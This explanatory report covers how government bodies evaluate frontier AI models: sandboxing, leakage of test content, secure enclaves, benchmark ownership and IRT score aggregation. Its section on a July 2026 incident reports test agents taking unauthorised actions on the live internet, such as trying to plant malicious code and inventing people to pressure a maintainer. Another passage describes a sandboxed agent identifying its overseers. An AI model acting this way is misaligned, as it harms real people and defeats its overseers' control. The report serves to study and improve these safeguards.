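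Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a criminal group can find software flaws but is usually caught while moving through a victim's network. A government evaluator with that information would test whether models can help attackers stay hidden, while a university would have to guess which skill the group lacked. The evaluator can also have specialists with security clearances judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, and can show them material that it could not send to an ordinary contractor.

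Secret information also limits who can help. UK AISI divides its staff into named groups that see only what they need to, and it uses code names for AI companies and for each testing exercise. If the reason for a task is secret, most outside experts can't judge whether the task is a good one. The tests that draw most on a government's special knowledge may therefore get the least independent criticism.

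People are probably the largest cost of building a test. If five experts each spent 20 hours on a simulation like The Last Ones, the baseline alone would take 100 hours, not counting the work of building the simulation. Government also pays less than the companies that compete for the same staff, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that UK AISI has still recruited top technical talent. AISI also shares some of the work, and says it had partnerships with 22 organisations by early 2024.

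Running the test also costs money. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, can use a billion tokens per model.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed in August that in 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

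AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

#### What went wrong in the design

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The year before, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had described three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits what an agent can run, host isolation stops it from breaking into the host computer, and network isolation limits what it can reach. In July the host isolation worked and the agents did not escape, but AISI had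 left the network open. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The tasks were part of the problem. In some runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The Autonomous Systems standard requires only one solved sample, which would not necessarily reveal such a mistake in other runs. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed, so better prompts alone would not have prevented the incident.

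Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or forbidden them to do so. The standard forbids contributors from encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe or illegal in the real world. That rule covers the instructions a test's author writes, so it doesn't help if the agent comes up with such an action itself.

AISI's monitoring was also too slow. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had been relying on general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

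The open network also made the test's results less reliable. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent, so the usual formulas for the margin of error don't apply to them. This also makes the two models difficult to compare. Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, but some of the Mythos 5 runs may have influenced others.

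#### The pause and the changes

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. It had promised three changes and said it had now made them:

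- **Internet access:** Staff must justify access for each test, and AISI planned finer controls over what agents in cyber ranges could reach.
- **Monitoring:** AISI monitors evaluations as they run. It had said that the new system would be able to flag or block actions outside the test's scope.
- **Test design:** Designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limit the possible damage in advance. AISI also said it would add checks that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route.

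Live monitoring would probably have shortened the incident, but a message to a stranger can do harm before anyone reads the alert. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, warned against relying on detection after the fact. The network controls matter more because they can prevent the contact. They also don't depend on the model's good behaviour, a property AISI (2026) called essential in a later investigation of why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

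An evaluator that disconnects a test from the internet should check that the disconnection works by trying to get out of the test environment before putting an agent inside. OpenAI described a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular had meant to isolate its hacking tasks from the internet, but a configuration mistake let the models reach it.

The evaluator should also check what an agent can learn from inside the sandbox. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite countermeasures. Those details could help an agent recognise a test or target the people who run it.

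Tighter controls make tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. One compromise is to copy the necessary websites and tools into the test environment and simulate the people an agent might contact. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations testing for similar behaviour, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations protect real people, but an agent may behave differently if it realises that the people it contacts are simulated. Even in the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

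## Keeping test content from the model's developer

An evaluator that tests a model on its developer's servers has to send its questions there. The developer, which could gain the most from knowing a private test, therefore receives it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem because the developer has secrets too. The problem is mutual when each side wants some of the information that the other wants to keep private.

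An evaluator might want the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are among a developer's most valuable property. A developer that has lent out a model without safeguards also wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it has no interest in the test questions. The easiest way to check is to monitor the evaluator's traffic, which contains those questions.

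### Where content can leak

| Route | What it can give away |
|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the developer's servers | The questions and, in agent tasks, the files and tools the agent works with |
| The developer's logs | The same material, kept for longer, together with the model's answers |
| Monitoring for misuse | The most dangerous-looking questions, which staff may read |
| Reports and meetings | The skills tested, the scoring method and any examples |
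| Contractors and outside AI graders | Tasks, answers and marking rubrics |
| The open internet | Whatever an agent posts, uploads or types into a search engine |

The evaluator normally keeps the answer key, but a log can partly replace it. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, its log contains those correct answers. The company could pay experts to find and correct the other 20%.

An AI grader can leak even more test content. If the evaluator marks answers with another company's commercial model, that company receives each question and its rubric.

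Most leaks of this kind are probably accidental. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data because they used services whose terms did not rule out training on users' conversations. The survey counted 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them the company trained on.

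An agent with internet access can also leave material from a test in public view, as one did during UK AISI's July 2026 incident.

Some leaks reveal the test method but not the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had run, and it weakened the emission controls at other times. Volkswagen probably could not have written that software without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer would need less ingenuity, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and it controls the model throughout.

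A developer can game a test even if it knows only which number the evaluator reports. If the evaluator counts only how many dangerous requests a safety filter catches, for example, a developer can score well with a filter that also blocks thousands of harmless requests.

### Promises not to keep the questions

The simplest protection is a non-logging agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. In 2024, UK AISI listed such guarantees as one way to protect the integrity of its tests. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators are offered this option or can verify that a company keeps its promise.

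A contract lets the evaluator demand a remedy if the developer breaks its promise. But the evaluator first has to discover the breach, and the evidence is on the developer's computers. The agreement also depends on the company's staff knowing where the data goes. A promise that covers only the main log would not cover copies in backups and monitoring systems. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that private questions could end up in later training despite a contract and a no-logging system. Canary strings also depend on the developer's cooperation.

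Evaluators also have little leverage to demand strict terms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, Kelly (2026) covered reports in September that the institute would not get new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has since tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before release, so the refusals did not end its access. But a developer that can refuse testing without penalty has little reason to let evaluators inspect its logs.

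### Limiting what people know

An evaluator has more control over its own staff. UK AISI's need-to-know groups each have a list of named members, so the institute can tell who had access if something leaks. Its code names should keep anyone who reads a stray email from learning whose model it is testing or that a release is near. The institute also hardens its staff's computers against attack and regularly has people try to break into its development systems to test them.

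These measures protect the developer's secrets at least as much as the evaluator's. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically and dividing duties among staff. All of these measures depend on the people on the list being trustworthy, and none of them affects what the developer sees on its own servers.

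The evaluator can also tell the developer what it found without revealing the whole test. It might report that a model solved 14 of 20 tasks about memory errors in browsers but withhold the test programs. In 2024, UK AISI was still working out with companies how much to share for them to trust its results and fix problems.

This protection weakens after several reports on similar tasks, because a developer can then guess what the next test will cover and tune its model towards it.

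### Sending only part of a test

A stronger option is to hold some questions back, because a developer can't log questions it never receives. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully private one, because of the risk of leakage. MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, holds some prompts for its AILuminate safety test in reserve, and no model has ever processed them.

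Holding questions back can also help detect a leak. Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions and sends a random 200 to a company's current model. A year later, it sends all 400 to the company's next model. If that model does much better on the 200 questions the company received earlier, those questions have probably leaked. The random split makes the two halves about equally hard, which is difficult to achieve when the second set is newly written.

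Splitting the questions into halves makes the results less precise. For a model that solves 50% of the questions, the 95% margin of error in the first year rises from 4.9 to 6.9 points. In the second year, the margin on the difference between the halves is 9.8 points, so a small leak would go unnoticed. By then the evaluator has also sent all of its questions and must write new ones.

### Publishing answers as hashes

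Hashing hides the answers to a test while letting anyone check a guess. A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Websites use this method to check passwords without storing them. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed it for tests on subjects such as biological weapons, where a published answer key would be dangerous:

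1. Experts write questions and hash their answers. They mix each question into its hash, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes for the whole test.
2. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps the questions for which enough experts gave an answer and their hashes agree. The auditor never sees the answers themselves.
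4. The auditor publishes the questions and hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

Changing one character of an answer produces a completely different hash, so the answers must be short and unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. They must also be hard to guess, because an attacker could find the answer to a yes-or-no question in two attempts.

Bricman recommends deliberately slow hash functions to make guessing take longer. With the settings he describes, one core of an ordinary processor calculates about one hash a minute. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemicals would need about a week on one core, but under two hours on 100. A language model could shorten the search by ranking the most likely candidates first. Honest users would also have to wait, since checking 1,000 answers would take almost 17 hours on one core.

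Hashing the answers doesn't hide the questions, so a developer can still hire experts to answer them and train on their answers. It suits a public test on a dangerous subject better than a private evaluation. It also doesn't work for open-ended answers, because two good explanations almost never use exactly the same words.

### Secure enclaves

Both sides could give their secrets to a neutral organisation that runs the test for them. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, since developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave replaces the intermediary with hardware that runs agreed code on data neither the machine's owner nor the other party can read.

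The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a digital signature that outsiders can check. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only unreadable data.

The chip then calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it, producing an attestation. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects, because any change to the software would produce a different hash.

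An attestation proves only which software is running. If that software secretly sent the questions to the developer, the attestation would still be valid. The parties therefore need software they can inspect, ideally built so that anyone can reproduce it exactly from the public source code. They also have to disable remote logins and restrict outgoing messages.

#### An enclave evaluation step by step

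In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, a developer and an evaluator take seven steps:

1. They agree to work together. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the test and its own code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests the attestation and checks it.
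4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model or invented questions in the right format.
5. Each uploads its real material and code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. A party may black out sensitive lines, but software checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
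7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen. It then shuts down.

The parties still need some trust, because the scheme fails if the chip's secrets leak, the approved software has a serious flaw, or the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against a user. But two large companies are less likely to collude than someone is to carelessly copy a log, which is enough to break a promise not to keep logs.

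#### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of UK AISI's secret data. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

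Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the human steps took the other 96% or so of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation once the model and data were in the enclave.

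The trial was mainly a rehearsal of the approval process. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset, and the researcher running the evaluation could see the model's architecture. In a real test, the code and the architecture might both be secret.

#### The 2026 trial

The Double-Blind Evaluation framework, published in November 2026, went further by using real secrets. Trask and colleagues put Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave and gave it reserve AILuminate prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's responses and judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the milestone the 2024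 trial did not reach.

The paper gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the trial. Using the same type of chip, Rajore and colleagues found that the language model Llama 2 7B took about 1% longer per item in an enclave and the much smaller BERT took 18% longer. The overhead therefore seems low for larger models, at least on a single chip.

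The same experiments included a purely cryptographic method, in which the two sides' computers exchange encrypted messages throughout the test and neither side has to trust special hardware. Llama 2 took more than 200 times as long with this method as it did in the enclave. A test of 5,153 items would have taken about 17.6 hours instead of less than 5 minutes.

The 2026 trial offered weaker protection than the framework is supposed to provide. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders also could not recreate an exact copy of the enclave's operating system. Most importantly, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so an evaluator that wanted protection from Google had to partly trust Google. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would remove much of this weakness.

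#### What the trials leave open

Neither trial shows that the method works for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of those exchanges could reveal proprietary details about the model.

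Agent tasks are harder still because an agent writes and runs new code that nobody can approve in advance, whereas both trials sent prompts to a model and collected its responses. A simulation like The Last Ones also needs a network of computers. The evaluator could perhaps keep that network on its own machines and connect it to the model through an encrypted channel, but neither trial tried this.

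Grading open-ended responses worked in the AVERI test because people marked them outside the enclave. For thousands of responses, the evaluator would need an AI grader. It could run the grader on its own computers, if the developer agreed to release every response, or fit it into the enclave with the tested model, but the trials used neither approach.

Elicitation would also be slow because it involves repeated changes to prompts and tools. If each code change took as long to approve as the evaluation did in 2024, ten changes would take about four and a half hours, and Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at once. They also report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so such delays could take up much of a test period.

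### Running the weights directly

An evaluator that has the model's weights can test the model without using the developer's servers. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had no opportunity to log the questions. This protection doesn't depend on DeepSeek's honesty or on a special chip.

But CAISI rented cloud hardware, so it still had to trust the cloud company. To remove that risk, an evaluator needs its own machines or an enclave in the cloud.

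This option is mostly limited to open-weight models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading proprietary model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. When CAISI compares Chinese and American models, it can keep its private questions from the Chinese developer of an open-weight model, but it has to send the same questions to American companies if it tests their models on their servers. Over time, contamination could favour the American models.

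### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

These protections do little if the developer already owns the test. Ownership was the issue in a January 2025 dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had announced its o3 model's results on these problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the questions for that set.

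Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for the work. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI later said it should have communicated better.

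The main protection against training on the FrontierMath problems was a promise, which Epoch AI called a "verbal agreement" in a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

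None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The holdout set allows only a rough check. For a model that solves half of the problems, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on the 250 known problems and the 50 held-out ones is about 15 points, so a 10-point advantage from leaked solutions could easily look like chance.

Ownership also affected who else could use FrontierMath. Epoch AI could evaluate any company's model and publish the score, but it could not share the questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission. A government evaluator that wanted to run the test itself would have needed the consent of a company it tests. When a government commissions tests from a contractor that also works for AI developers, as Scale AI does, the contract should specify, before any questions are written, who will own them and who may see them.

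### What developers are told

Developers have good reasons to ask for more than a score. They can't repair a weakness that nobody describes to them, and several of the clearest benefits of government testing have come from detailed disclosure. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two accounts from the companies themselves:

- CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker control it remotely during a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.
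- The British and American bodies attacked several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Their findings led Anthropic to change the system's design.

CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. All were fixed before the model's release. For this to work, developers also have to share information with the evaluator. UK AISI said that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI provided.

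A developer may also know how to make a test better. After METR, an independent evaluator then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still rather give evaluators more information about the model, because this keeps the test independent, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

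The case for disclosure is strongest for tests of safeguards. A developer usually needs to see how an attack gets past a filter before it can fix the filter, and the attack loses most of its value as a test once the fix works. The case is weaker for questions that measure dangerous knowledge, because the developer can respond to a high score by strengthening its safeguards without seeing the questions, and the evaluator will want to reuse the questions on the next model.

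A developer that thinks a score is wrong can't find a fault in the test from the score alone. The evaluator could share its settings, its error counts and the transcripts of a few disputed tasks, then retire those tasks. It would lose far fewer questions this way than by handing over the whole test. If even a few transcripts are too sensitive to share, someone with the right clearance and no stake in the result could review them instead.

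## Combining public and private results

An evaluator's public and private tests each produce a separate score. Officials usually want to know how capable the model is overall and how it compares with competing models, so someone has to combine the scores. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed percentages for eight benchmarks and gave no combined score. By May 2026 it was calculating one, which it used to estimate how far the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind American models.

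CAISI's results table covers nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, are held out.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
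| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| | **Combined score** | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

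### Why averages mislead

The simplest way to combine these results is to average each column. That gives GPT-5.4 mini 72.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 72.1%, although DeepSeek equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on every test they both took. GPT-5.4 mini comes out ahead because technical problems left it without an ARC-AGI-2 score, so that hard test lowers only DeepSeek's average. On the eight tests where both have scores, DeepSeek averages 75.4%.

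*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates this problem with eight imaginary security products and six kinds of attack. About a third of the results were missing, and some products had faced mostly easy attacks. The products' average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.81 with their true quality, where 1 is a perfect match, and the third-best product had the highest average. In another simulation, where every system took every test, average scores ranked the systems in the correct order.

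Percentages also make equal gaps look equally important when they aren't. A model that improves from 50% to 60% raises its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) from 1 to 1.5. One that improves from 89% to 99% also gains 10 points, but its odds rise from about 8 to 99.

### The one-parameter model

Item Response Theory (IRT) deals with both problems by estimating ability and difficulty together. Exam researchers developed it to compare students and questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

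p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and at two units higher it is 88%. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7.

A computer program estimates θ for every model and δ for every task by adjusting the values until the predicted chances of success fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible. A task that even strong models fail gets a high difficulty. Skipping that task doesn't give a model an unfair advantage, because the program estimates a model's ability only from the tasks it attempted and accounts for their difficulty.

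This works only if the models' tests overlap. If American and Chinese models had taken entirely different tasks, the program could not distinguish a more capable group from one given easier tasks. In his simulations, Kang required at least three systems for each test.

If every model attempts every task, the one-parameter version ranks the models by how many tasks they solved, after any weighting. Solving a hard task then counts no more than solving an easy one. The two-parameter version adds a parameter, a, that measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones, so that p = σ(a(θ − δ)). If strong and weak models pass a faulty task equally often, its value of a is near zero and it hardly affects the result.

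CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. It also requires fewer estimates, which matters because CAISI had data from only 35 models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. Tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread. This doesn't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong, but CAISI could check it by refitting the scale without some of the models.

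A deeper problem is that one number can't describe everything a model can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and acknowledged that the method's assumption that a single number can capture ability is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A combined score is therefore most useful for comparing models with similar strengths.

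### What 460 points mean

CAISI converts θ to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). A 400-point lead therefore means ten times the odds. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model and every task would leave the predictions unchanged.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, which means about 14 times the odds. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task:

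| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

These predictions are for single tasks. A whole benchmark usually shows a smaller difference in odds because it mixes easy and hard tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the four kinds of task in the table, DeepSeek would score about 38% and GPT-5.5 about 67%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success would be about three times DeepSeek's. This is why the odds on PortBench, for example, can differ by a factor of about 4.5 when the combined scores imply a factor of 14.

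The margins in CAISI's table are 95% intervals. If the errors are independent, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 ± 40 points, which means its odds of success are 11 to 18 times as high. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 ± 54 points, so the two may be equally capable.

The uncertainty such a margin covers depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for chance in which questions the test contains. A significant difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always good evidence that they differ on similar questions. CAISI did not specify which kind of margin it gave for its combined scores.

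### The eight-month lag

CAISI also used the scores to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones in time. It plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one straight trend line for each country. In a later report, CAISI explained that the lines include only frontier models, those more capable than any earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and CAISI estimated that Chinese models were generally about eight months behind.

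The scale behind this estimate is based on 16 benchmarks, including the nine in the table. Older tests help to compare models that were never run on the newer ones.

The margin of ±28 points on DeepSeek's score changes the lag by only about half a month. This assumes that the best American score rose from around 800 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 1260 with GPT-5.5 by the end of April 2026, or more than 50 points a month.

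The choice of tests matters more, as results for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, show. CAISI found that its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, but its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 was about six months older than GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 was four months older. UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On The Last Ones, the closest match was Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag therefore ranged from four to almost seven months depending on the test, and policymakers who care mainly about cyberattacks should not rely on the overall figure.

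### Public scores against held-out scores

V4 Pro looked better in DeepSeek's own report than in CAISI's results. CAISI pointed out that it did worse on tests missing from that report, including the two held-out ones. Contamination could explain this. The two software engineering benchmarks allow a rough check:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
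|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 points behind | 34 points behind |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 points behind | 16 points behind |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 point ahead | 3 points ahead |

Chance can't explain why DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by so much more on PortBench. The difference between the two gaps is about 27 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points based on the standard errors CAISI published in July.

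But the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini counts against contamination as the main cause. CAISI had chosen that model for a cost comparison because it was the only American model that neither did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. If contamination had raised DeepSeek's public scores much more than GPT-5.4 mini's, DeepSeek should have fallen behind on PortBench, but it was slightly ahead.

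Two models being compared may still be contaminated to a similar degree. OpenAI found that models from three American companies could reproduce some official fixes from SWE-bench Verified, so a comparison between two models shows at most which one gained more from contamination.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. Strong models have little room to pull ahead on SWE-bench Verified, because faulty tasks hold scores down and many of the remaining tasks are easy for all of them. PortBench leaves them more room. A model that is much better than DeepSeek could therefore lead by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 34 on PortBench even without contamination.

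The kind of task matters too. In CAISI's July figures, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench. This 23-point swing between two American models is almost as large as DeepSeek's. Anthropic may have trained its models more heavily for the kind of work in SWE-bench Verified, as Ho and colleagues' results weakly suggest, or Opus 4.8 may have seen more of the answers, and the scores fit either explanation.

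DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, a wider gap than on either held-out test. So DeepSeek's weak results are not limited to held-out tests, and may have more to do with long agent tasks and abstract reasoning than with whether a test is public.

#### A design that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of contamination, CAISI could build a private counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, as researchers did for GSM8k, by collecting new bug reports in the same way. If DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public tasks and 25 on the private ones, contamination would be the likely cause. If it trailed by about 7 points on both, the large gap on PortBench would have to come from the difficulty or type of its tasks.

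*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that works this way. Experts wrote 820 reasoning problems in a single process, and Meta then split them into two balanced sets, publishing 615 and keeping 205 private. All 820 were private when Meta tested its first group of models, so any difference between those models' scores on the two sets reflected difficulty or chance. If a later model does much better on the public set, relative to the private one, than the first group did, it has probably seen the public problems.

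Even with this many problems, if each were pass-or-fail, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points for a model that solves half of them. Partial credit and repeated attempts would narrow the margin somewhat. The problems took about 11 hours each to write and check, or roughly 9,000 hours in all.

### Imputed scores

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and imputed the 32% score by using IRT to estimate how the model would have done on the full test. Other models attempted the remaining tasks, so CAISI already has estimates of their difficulty. It estimates the model's ability from the tasks the model did attempt, then uses the IRT formula to calculate the model's chance of solving each remaining task. If those chances were 80%, 30% and 10% for three remaining tasks, the model would solve 1.2 of them on average.

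An imputed score makes the table easier to read but adds no evidence about the model. It should have a wider margin of error than a score from the full test. The July table gives no margin for DeepSeek's 32, although the other models' scores on the same test have standard errors of about 3 points. CAISI also hasn't explained whether it estimated DeepSeek's ability from hacking tasks alone. If it used results from every domain, DeepSeek's strong mathematics results would have raised its imputed hacking score.

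Runs that fail for technical reasons cause a similar problem. Patel and colleagues treat them as missing rather than as wrong answers. GPT-5.4 had a 2.3% failure rate at its highest reasoning setting, and counting those failures as wrong put its average below that of the next setting down. When they left out the failed runs, the highest setting came first. Leaving out failed runs is fair when a server crashes, but it overrates the model when the model itself causes the failure, for instance by reasoning until it runs out of tokens. An evaluator therefore has to check the logs for the cause.

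In CAISI's formula, a model either solves a task or fails it, so partial credit is harder to include. PortBench gives partial credit, and CAISI has not described how it includes those scores when fitting the formula. Patel and colleagues convert each partial score to log-odds and fit those values instead.

### Weights and dropped tests

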